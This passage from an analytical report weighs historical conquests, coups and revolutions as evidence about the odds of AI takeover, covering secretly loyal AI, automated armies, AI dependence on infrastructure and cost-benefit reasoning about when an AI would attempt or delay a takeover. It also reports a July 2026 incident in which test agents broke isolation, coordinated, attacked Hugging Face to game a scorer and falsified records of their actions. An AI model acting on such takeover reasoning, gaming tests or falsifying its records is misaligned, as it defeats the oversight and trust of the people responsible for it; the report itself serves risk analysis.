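Kokotajlo's historical cases are a useful comparison because the winners were outsiders who knew little about the states they attacked. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men. By his final assault on the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, in 1521, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 local allies. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during a civil war and a devastating plague. Afonso de Albuquerque captured strategic ports around the Indian Ocean in the few years after 1506, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers.

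Kokotajlo argues that these men had better technology than their enemies, but not overwhelmingly so. He thinks they also had more experience of conquest, which made them better at strategy and diplomacy. They allied with people who resented the local ruler, and in Mexico they later betrayed those allies. On this view, an AI system might be able to take over without miraculous weapons or perfect persuasion, just by being somewhat better than its opponents at choosing allies and making plans.

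After readers pointed out the importance of disease, Kokotajlo limited his conclusion to "times of chaos & disruption". He withdrew that limit after reading three history books on the subject. His best reason is Afonso, who succeeded without help from plague or civil war. But Afonso wanted ports, not whole empires. The two conquerors who took over empires both had help from epidemics and divisions among their enemies, so Kokotajlo's own evidence seems to support the limit.

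The choice of cases is another weakness. Kokotajlo found Afonso by looking for a third success to put beside the other two, and that search would not have turned up failed expeditions. This undermines his reply that three such conquerors from one small region and period can hardly be a coincidence. He acknowledges that he is not a historian and that the cases prove nothing about AI.

Like several of the vanguards, Cortés had a small core and a very large coalition. Spaniards made up only about 1% of his army at Tenochtitlan. The Aztecs still had at least 80,000 warriors to defend the capital, and his allies gave him an army that could fight them. An AI system without soldiers of its own would have to find similar allies, and could look for them among a divided elite.

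### Would factions prefer an AI ally to a human rival?

Kokotajlo describes a hypothetical conflict between two groups of people, one of which has AI advisers. That group wins, but by the end its advisers have become the real rulers and use the people who obey them to suppress everyone else. The AI acts for itself, but it gets its power from humans who think they are using it.

People have made this kind of mistake before. Kerensky's government armed the Bolsheviks' supporters to stop Kornilov, and Sihanouk joined the Cambodian communists he had been persecuting. Because another enemy seemed more urgent, both strengthened a group they had good reason to distrust.

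An AI ally could look safer than either of those. Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI systems, "if successfully controlled", do not build their own power bases, take bribes or challenge a leader out of conviction. This would appeal to a ruler who feared his own officers, as Batista did. Forethought expects leaders to push for obedient AI even if they have no plan to seize power, because it would serve their everyday interests.

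AI might also deepen the divisions that make such an ally attractive. Forethought mentions job losses, sharper international rivalry, and disputes over whether AI systems should have rights. It notes that researchers have linked such upheaval to a higher risk of coups.

The phrase "if successfully controlled" is also the basis of a good objection. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson for AXRP, argued that a company able to build an AI with a hidden loyalty to its bosses should worry that the AI has hidden aims of its own. Executives with comfortable lives might not take even a small risk of handing it power.

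Davidson replied that the company might have better tests than outsiders and might already have judged the system safe enough to release. But he accepted part of Filan's point. Plotters would probably want to spread their AI through the army faster than they otherwise would, so fear of losing control of it should deter some of them.

Davidson also expects AI that is secretly loyal to certain people to become possible before AI that successfully hides aims of its own. A company could devote a huge research effort to training a system to pass particular tests, whereas a system acting for itself would have to work out how to pass them unaided. If he is right, human plotters would get the first opportunities. An AI takeover could still follow, but it would probably begin with people who believed they controlled the AI.

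A second objection is that rival factions would have AI systems of their own. Forethought agrees that a small group would struggle to take over a country if everyone had similar capabilities, but it worries that capabilities will be unequal. Rising costs could leave only a few developers, a leading developer could use AI to extend its lead, and a government could merge the remaining projects. Elite fracture therefore seems most dangerous when one faction has much better AI than the others, since evenly matched factions are more likely to keep one another in check.

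### Armies without soldiers

Anyone planning a coup today has to persuade some soldiers to take part and others not to interfere. Forethought argues that automated forces would remove the need for soldiers' consent. One person might then need only to control the machines.

Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways human security forces restrain a government. If a government treats its soldiers and police too badly, or harms the communities they come from, they may stage a coup or let someone else overthrow it. Individual soldiers and whole units can also refuse orders. Automation weakens both checks. Kulveit and colleagues are mainly concerned with what this would allow governments to do to their own citizens, and their argument does not depend on the AI having plans of its own.

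Even a partly automated army could be vulnerable. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. Davidson describes an automated army in which 10% of the machines are secretly loyal to the plotters and the other 90% do nothing in a constitutional crisis. That could be enough for a coup to succeed. Most of the Petrograd garrison similarly stayed out of the fighting in October 1917.

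Rulers also need cooperation from the rest of society. Davidson cites a military government in Ghana that had to give way to a more democratic one because dissatisfaction was widespread. He thinks sufficiently powerful AI could change this by replacing the people who refuse to cooperate.

Automation would make victory harder for an ordinary vanguard. Human soldiers may go home when their pay is late or accept village elders' promise of safe passage, but machines would not. A government with automated forces could therefore keep fighting long after human soldiers would have given up. The danger would shift from mass desertion to control over the machines' orders, and this would help a company executive, a president or an AI system more than it would help guerrillas.

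Machines running copies of the same software could all fail together, whereas human garrisons may defect one after another, as in Granovetter's model. Forethought warns that if one developer's AI designed most of an army's equipment, much of that equipment could share the same weaknesses. It recommends buying from several independent developers and ensuring that no one person can direct enough of the force to stage a coup.

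It is unclear whether anyone could secretly control a whole automated army. Davidson expects such an army to have hundreds of different AI systems running hundreds of kinds of equipment, with contractors and other AI systems checking the designs. He thinks it "might be really hard" to build hidden control into all of it. He was talking about a plot by an AI company, but an AI system acting alone would face the same difficulty and would lack an executive's authority to approve designs or dismiss staff who objected.

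Automated forces could make coups less likely. Human soldiers often join the side they expect to win, but a machine that reliably followed the law would not join a coup however strong the plotters looked. Forethought recommends training AI systems to follow the law, but acknowledges that it is hard to specify what they should do when authorities disagree about what is legal, as they tend to in a constitutional crisis.

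### Could AI survive the collapse of a state?

AI systems are badly suited to most of the situations in which vanguards won. Poor peasants could feed and shelter Castro's first guerrillas, but an advanced AI system needs constant electricity, data centres full of specialised chips, cooling, network connections, spare parts and technicians. The chips come from a supply chain that crosses several countries, and nobody could rebuild it during a civil war.

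In its need for outside maintenance, an AI system is more like the Afghan air force, which relied on foreign contractors for repairs, than like the Taliban. The Taliban needed much less, so they could keep fighting while the state collapsed.

State collapse would damage many of the things AI needs. Power station workers may stop turning up when their wages lose value, as Lon Nol's soldiers had reason to do. Fighting can cut fuel supplies and transmission lines, and foreign companies stop delivering parts to a war zone. The damage gets worse the longer the crisis lasts, and the wars behind the seven vanguard victories often lasted years.

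A data centre is also much easier to find than a guerrilla camp. A government too weak to send an army into the mountains might still be able to cut the power to a known building. This would not destroy an AI system that had copies elsewhere, but each copy would also need working computers and electricity.

An AI system that took power by wrecking the economy could destroy its only means of staying in power. The Bolsheviks could feed their army by seizing grain in a ruined economy, but AI hardware needs electricity and replacement parts, which depend on working industry.

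### How much does this dependence protect governments?

AI systems' dependence on electricity protects states less in a short political crisis than in a long war. A state can collapse while the power supply still works, as Kerensky's government did in Petrograd, and an army can stop obeying orders within a week without any damage to the grid.

People might also keep the machines running without supporting an AI takeover, or even knowing about one. Engineers could keep working because they needed their wages or thought the system was working for a legitimate government. These people could protect an AI system's supplies, as peasants and the urban underground protected Castro's.

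Power station and data centre workers could stop working. The Bolsheviks got by when the State Bank's staff refused to release money, but these workers would have much more leverage over an AI system that needed them every hour.

Robots could eventually do that work. Forethought quotes a rough estimate that humanoid robots cost $18 an hour to operate, which could fall below $1 with mass production. It adds that matching people at every task would require significant technological progress. The robots would also need mines, factories and power stations, so an AI system could become self-sufficient only after the economy had worked well for a long time. Robots therefore make takeover more plausible in a rich, heavily automated country, but do little for a system trying to exploit a collapse before that automation exists.

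States could also come to depend on AI systems. Kulveit and colleagues describe states that rely less on their citizens' taxes and more on AI systems and the profits they generate. They compare these states to countries funded by oil revenue, whose governments can ignore their citizens. If AI also ran much of the administration, turning it off could do the government more immediate harm than leaving it on. This would resemble a lasting loss of control more than a temporary period of state weakness.

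*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries to prevent extreme concentrations of power. This would make it harder for one group to control all the most powerful AI. Systems abroad could also keep running while one country fell apart, so governments would have to cooperate to shut them down.

The replies do not make it plausible that an AI system could fight its way to power through a ruined country. The more plausible danger is a brief crisis in a working economy, when the government has lost control of its forces or cannot make decisions in time, and people with authority still want the AI switched on. A takeover in those conditions would look more like a military coup than like most of the vanguard victories.

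### What happened in July 2026?

A large group of AI agents recently coordinated without permission, which makes one requirement for an AI takeover less speculative. An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps with little human direction. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were trying to get passing scores on a cybersecurity test, and nothing in the published findings suggests they tried to control a government.

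OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the incident, two from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them later took part in the attack.

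Many of these agents had been given impossible tasks by mistake. They shared ideas for cheating but assumed that the automated scorer would check how they had obtained their answers. The attack on Hugging Face was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked so that they could deceive it.

More than 50 agents joined the coordination within a few hours of the first message. One became a central organiser and, while it was active, sent roughly a tenth of all assignments. Other agents passed on parts of their work. In a random sample of 30 agents, Wijk and colleagues found that nine had received work traceable to the organiser. Some agents also risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to gather information for the rest.

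This supports Kokotajlo's expectation that AI systems will be good at coordinating. It is weaker evidence that they could form a lasting coalition, because these agents had very similar goals and their cooperation lasted only days. A vanguard has to hold together under attack and bring in allies who want different things. The agents also did not have to win over any people, control territory or keep their own computers running.

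The investigation has limits. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI and looked mostly at events between 7 and 13 July. Their data lacked a small part of the activity of the agents under investigation, and some of those agents had falsified small parts of the records of their own actions. The researchers also had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

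Opinions differ on how alarming the incident was. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote in a personal post, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), that compared with the cheating known six months earlier, it felt "more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover. Ben Bernstein of the security company Huntress gave a more mundane explanation in TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach*, saying that the researchers had essentially triggered the incident by setting about 200 impossible tasks.

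Bernstein's explanation is probably right about the trigger, but it is only partly reassuring. People will give AI systems badly designed tasks again, and the agents' response was far more organised than their developers had intended. Cotra's comparison is harder to assess, because there is no obvious scale for measuring the distance between deceiving a scorer and governing a country.

How OpenAI discovered the attack also matters for the argument about dependence. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), the attack peaked from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th, and the next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data was affected. One of OpenAI's monitoring tools raised an alert on the 19th, and on the 20th the company found evidence that its own agents were responsible.

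By then the attack was over. Wijk and colleagues found that it wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, though they do not know why so many ended then. The agents had depended on OpenAI's computers throughout, which fits the objection about dependence. But OpenAI did not use its control of those computers to stop the attack, because its staff did not know about it.

OpenAI has since said it will restrict agents' internet access, isolate them more strictly and monitor their reasoning more closely. It also plans to pause some activity when staff cannot quickly identify the cause of a security alert.

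## How much should these cases change estimates of the odds of an AI takeover?

These cases should make people less confident that a small challenger is harmless, but they should change most estimates of the odds of an AI takeover only slightly. Those odds depend on how likely an AI system is to attempt a takeover and how likely the attempt is to succeed. The cases are evidence only about the chance of success, and only if AI systems face some of the same obstacles as human rebels.

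### How an average can hide a window

About 26% of the armed campaigns in Chenoweth's data succeeded, but some could have had much better odds than others. The invented numbers below illustrate this.

| | Campaigns | Success rate | Victories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside a window of state weakness | 20 | 80% | 16 |
| Outside a window | 80 | 12.5% | 10 |
| All | 100 | 26% | 26 |

In this example, a fifth of the campaigns account for 16 of the 26 victories, or about 62%. Applying the 26% average to a group inside a window would underestimate its chances by a factor of three.

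Nobody knows the real split. The average would also be 26% if windows made no difference. The 80% figure may be too high, because the Finnish Reds and the Bolsheviks' supporters in July 1917 both lost even though the governments they attacked had almost no troops at hand.

A challenger also has to recognise a window when it opens. Suppose a warning sign, such as unpaid soldiers, appears in 90% of campaigns inside a window but also in 30% of those outside one. Of the 100 campaigns, 18 inside a window and 24 outside one would then see the sign. On average, about 17 of those 42 would win, or 41%. The missing count of false alarms matters so much because a group that attacked whenever it saw the sign would lose more often than it won, even though a real window gave it an 80% chance of winning.

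### The value of waiting

Rare windows favour a challenger that can wait. If a window has a 2% chance of opening each year, the chance that at least one opens is about 4% over two years, 33% over twenty years (1 − 0.98²⁰) and 64% over fifty years.

The 2% is also invented. The nearest measured rate is for coups. *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (2026) finds coup activity in roughly 8% of countries in a given year, using records from about 130 countries between 1950 and 2021. At 8% a year, a country would have an 81% chance of coup activity at least once in twenty years.

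That figure would mislead anyone thinking about a particular country. Researchers have linked coups to weak economies, so the rate is probably much lower in the rich countries that build most advanced AI. A coup attempt is also a poor sign of a window for seizing power, because many governments defeat the attempt and keep control of their armies.

The calculation also assumes that the challenger survives the wait. HTS's founders took thirteen years to reach Damascus. Castro got a second chance after his failed 1953 attack only because of an amnesty.

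An AI system may have much less time. *Can the AI afford to wait?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers a system in training that has a goal its developers did not intend. If the system waits, further training may change that goal, or the developers may replace it with a better model. The post suggests that the system would weigh this "goal decay" against how quickly its chances of success were improving.

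For example, suppose a system has a 10% chance of success today and would have a 30% chance in a year. Waiting improves its odds only if the system has more than a one-in-three chance of still being in use, with the same goal, at the end of the year. If that chance is 25%, waiting gives it a 7.5% overall chance of success, so it does better to act now.

A system might get around the deadline by learning to manipulate its own training to protect its goal, although according to the post this probably wouldn't be easy. It might also accept being replaced by a successor with similar aims. A copy that escaped its developers' control could wait even longer if it could find computers to run on.

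Readers of the post disagreed about how carefully such a system would reason. One expected some systems to break out early whether or not it made sense. Another thought that any system with more than about a 5% chance of permanently disempowering humanity would behave quite rationally.

An impatient AI system would be less likely to succeed at each attempt but could make more of them. Twenty independent attempts with a 5% chance each would give a 64% chance of at least one success. The attempts would probably not be independent, though, because the first failure would alert developers and governments, much as Castro's victory alerted other Latin American governments. An impatient system could therefore be less dangerous than a patient one, provided that people noticed the failure and responded to it.

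### When failure costs more than the prize is worth

An AI system might also decide that a takeover is not worth attempting. Let G be what it would gain from a successful takeover, compared with continuing to cooperate, and let L be what it would lose if the attempt failed. If p is its chance of success, an attempt makes sense only when

p × G > (1 − p) × L

which is the same as saying that p is greater than L/(G + L). The rule has the same form as the garrison commander's calculation about when to give up.

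A system with modest goals can get most of what it wants by cooperating, so G is small. If failure means being shut down or retrained, L may be several times larger. When L is four times G, the system needs more than an 80% chance of success for an attempt to be worthwhile. A very ambitious system for which G is nine times L needs only a chance above 10%.

In the invented example above, a system that needed a 50% chance of success would not act at the average odds of 26%, or on a warning sign that raised those odds to 41%. It would act if it knew it was in a real window, with an 80% chance. Modest goals therefore protect well at ordinary odds, but much less when a government is already failing.

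The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a more general version of the argument in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*. He observes that the classic case for worrying about AI takeover assumes systems that could take over very easily and by many routes. If success is well short of certain, whether a system would try also depends on how bad failure would be for it and how good its best peaceful alternative is. He thinks these trade-offs are especially important for earlier, weaker systems.

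Carlsmith also explains why an AI system with a modest goal may still take over. He cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of a system that is asked to make at least one paperclip. It takes over the world so that it can keep checking that it has succeeded and make spares. If the system would lose almost nothing by taking over, even a tiny benefit can justify it.

Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill want developers to train this kind of caution into AI systems. In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), they propose systems that value each additional unit of money or computing power less than the one before. Thornley gives the example of a system that would choose $40 for certain over a coin toss for $100. The toss is worth $50 on average, so a system that only maximised money would choose the toss.

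One way to model this preference is to assume that the system values resources at the square root of their amount. The certain $40 is then worth about 6.3, and the coin toss only 5. By the same rule, a 50% chance of controlling everything is worth the same as a guaranteed quarter of it. If the value of extra resources fell faster than this, the system would accept a much smaller guaranteed share, so people might be able to pay it not to rebel.

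The proposal has two serious difficulties. Developers can afford to train systems only on small gambles, as *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* points out, so the systems' caution would have to carry over to vastly larger ones. Forethought also accepts that payment would not deter a system that was almost certain to win.

A reader of Forethought's newsletter raised the further problem that cautious AI systems might rebel only when nobody could stop them, so people would not get the warning that an early, failed attempt would give. The reply was that developers could pay systems to reveal evidence of their own unwanted goals. This might work, but only if the systems trusted the offer. The Taliban's promises of safe passage persuaded Afghan soldiers partly because nearby garrisons had already accepted them and lived. The first AI system to consider such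 an offer would have no earlier examples.

### Do human base rates apply to AI?

People who expect AI systems to face much the same constraints as human plotters usually start with the losses that conflict brings. In *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* (2024), the philosopher Leonard Dung argues that misaligned AI (AI with goals its designers did not want) would try to disempower humanity because that would help it achieve many different goals. Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, objected in the online discussion of the paper that war is usually more damaging and riskier than trade for rational parties who can negotiate. He thought AI systems would be more likely to compromise with people than fight them.

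A commenter on Carlsmith's essay argues that nearly everyone lives among powerful people and organisations that do not fully share their values. If this were enough to make a violent takeover worthwhile, history should contain many more attempts.

This argument is reasonable when challengers are roughly as strong as their rivals. It is weaker when the two sides are very unequal. Pizarro, for example, had little interest in a fair trade with the Incas. The argument is also more about how often people try to take power than about how often they succeed.

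Coordination is a second constraint. A coup fails if the plotters cannot trust one another, and a large population of AI systems might have the same problem. But unlike any group of human plotters, copies of one model start out with almost identical goals, which probably helped the agents that attacked Hugging Face cooperate.

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts an earlier step in the argument for AI takeover. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he separates three claims that people often treat as one: that power would help an agent achieve many different goals, that many agents will therefore pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. He points out that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he cares about other things too. The argument for AI takeover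 needs the third claim, and he thinks the argument's defenders have not established it.

Some of his evidence is less convincing. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine that it was superintelligent and that its only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. It refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. This shows that the model could recognise a terrible plan, but an answer in a conversation is a poor guide to what a system will do over days of independent work. The agents that attacked Hugging Face a month after his paper were only trying to get a passing score.

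In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), Christian Tarsney, also a philosopher, takes a position between the two sides. He treats an agent as more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of outcomes. He proves that agents with randomly chosen goals tend to prefer more power in some senses, but also that no such measure of power can rank every pair of options. An agent that is happy with most outcomes mainly wants protection from a few terrible ones, while an agent that is hard to please wants better odds of a few excellent ones. These are different kinds of power, and an agent may have to choose between them.

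The result is most informative about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. Tarsney expects most such agents to find that power tempting, unless they already have very good alternatives or would lose a great deal by trying. He thinks the theory may predict relatively little in a world of many strong rivals, where seeking power is dangerous. He leaves open how likely a system would be to try if its chances were limited and it stood to lose a lot by failing. Nearly every vanguard started in that position, so the theory is least helpful for the AI systems that most resemble them.

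The opposing case is that AI systems differ from human challengers in ways that make the historical rates a poor guide. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein accepts that rational parties usually prefer a bargain to a war, but he thinks two causes of failed bargaining are especially likely between people and AI. The first is bad information, since it is hard to measure what an AI system can do or to understand how it works. The second is that it is hard to make promises the other side will believe.

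Goldstein's argument is a good reply to Barnett because it starts from the same theory of war. It is a reason to raise estimates of the odds of conflict, but not of an AI victory. Human wars also begin with bad information and broken promises, and the weaker side often loses them.

If an AI system could out-plan every government and run millions of copies of itself, the fate of 20 men in the Sierra Maestra would be almost no evidence about its chances of taking over. This argument holds if such systems exist, but it assumes the ability that matters most. The obstacles that defeated most rebels would still matter for a system that plans only somewhat better than people and needs human engineers to keep it running.

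### Has anyone used coups or revolutions to calculate the odds?

Published work has used coups mainly as examples. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) compares a sudden AI takeover with the September 1973 coup in Chile. President Salvador Allende's coalition had increased its share of the vote from 36% to 44% only six months earlier, but he could do little to stop the army turning against him. Chin uses the case to show that an established government can lose control quickly to an opponent that plans in secret. He does not assign a probability, and one successful coup could not support one. Chile's army also had weapons and a chain of command, which an AI system would need to acquire.

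Forethought similarly uses the history of coups to explain how a small force might win, without turning the success rate into a forecast.

The most ambitious attempt to find base rates for AI takeover is Zach Freitas-Groff's *AGI catastrophe and takeover*. It looks at groups of past events that might resemble the arrival of superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that surpasses people in most kinds of thinking. Its summary covers the effect of humans on other species, known extinction risks, the resources that governments and companies control, earlier inventions, existing AI systems and faulty products, but not coups or revolutions.

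His estimates range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 for human extinction caused by AGI by 2070, and from 5% to 60% for AGI control over humanity's current resources. He later explained that the second range describes how much of civilisation's future will depend on AI, which could include systems that people still direct, so it is not an estimate of AI takeover as this report uses the term.

The width of these ranges is the most useful result. Comparing AI with a new species gives a very different answer from comparing it with a faulty car, and the data cannot show which comparison is right. Including revolutions would add another number without settling that question.

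Freitas-Groff's method for inventions also shows why AI's own record can't provide a base rate. He starts from a neutral assumption, written as Beta(0.5, 0.5), and updates it with the historical record. After n attempts with no successes, the estimated chance of success is 0.5/(n + 1). No AI system is known to have tried to take over a state, so n is zero and the formula just gives the starting assumption of 50%.

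### How far should an estimate move?

The vanguard cases show that a small core is no proof of safety, since Castro, Museveni and the first Taliban all began with a few dozen people and went on to take the capital. That the first hostile AI system would be small or outnumbered is therefore not a good reason to dismiss AI takeover.

The cases cannot show how likely an AI system is to attempt a takeover. Every vanguard had already decided to fight, so the record omits people who could have rebelled and chose not to. The cases are also weak evidence about the chance of success, because each winner took over only one country. Two of the new governments then fell to foreign armies. AI systems that controlled one state would still have to deal with the others.

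An illustrative calculation shows how these limits reduce the effect on an estimate. Suppose someone gives an AI takeover attempt a 10% chance of happening, and gives human history half the weight in judging whether it would succeed. The other half comes from arguments about AI itself. If the historical cases persuade this person to raise the human success rate from 5% to 25%, the estimated chance of a successful takeover rises by

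10% × 50% × 20 percentage points = 1 percentage point

Someone who thought an attempt was certain and relied entirely on history would change their estimate by the full 20 points, while someone who expected AI systems to overpower any government would not change it at all. Even the increase to 25% is probably too large for a group just starting out, because the published rate omits most early failures.

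*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes a 2023 conclusion by Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote Forethought's report on coups. She found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. The history of vanguards does not justify more confidence in either view.

Tests on AI systems could change estimates more than additional historical cases would. Developers can give the same system thousands of false opportunities to seize power and count how often it takes them, whereas no one could repeatedly test when Castro would rebel. The results would be hard to interpret if the system could recognise a test, but they would still be direct evidence about whether AI systems would try to seize power, which the historical record cannot provide.
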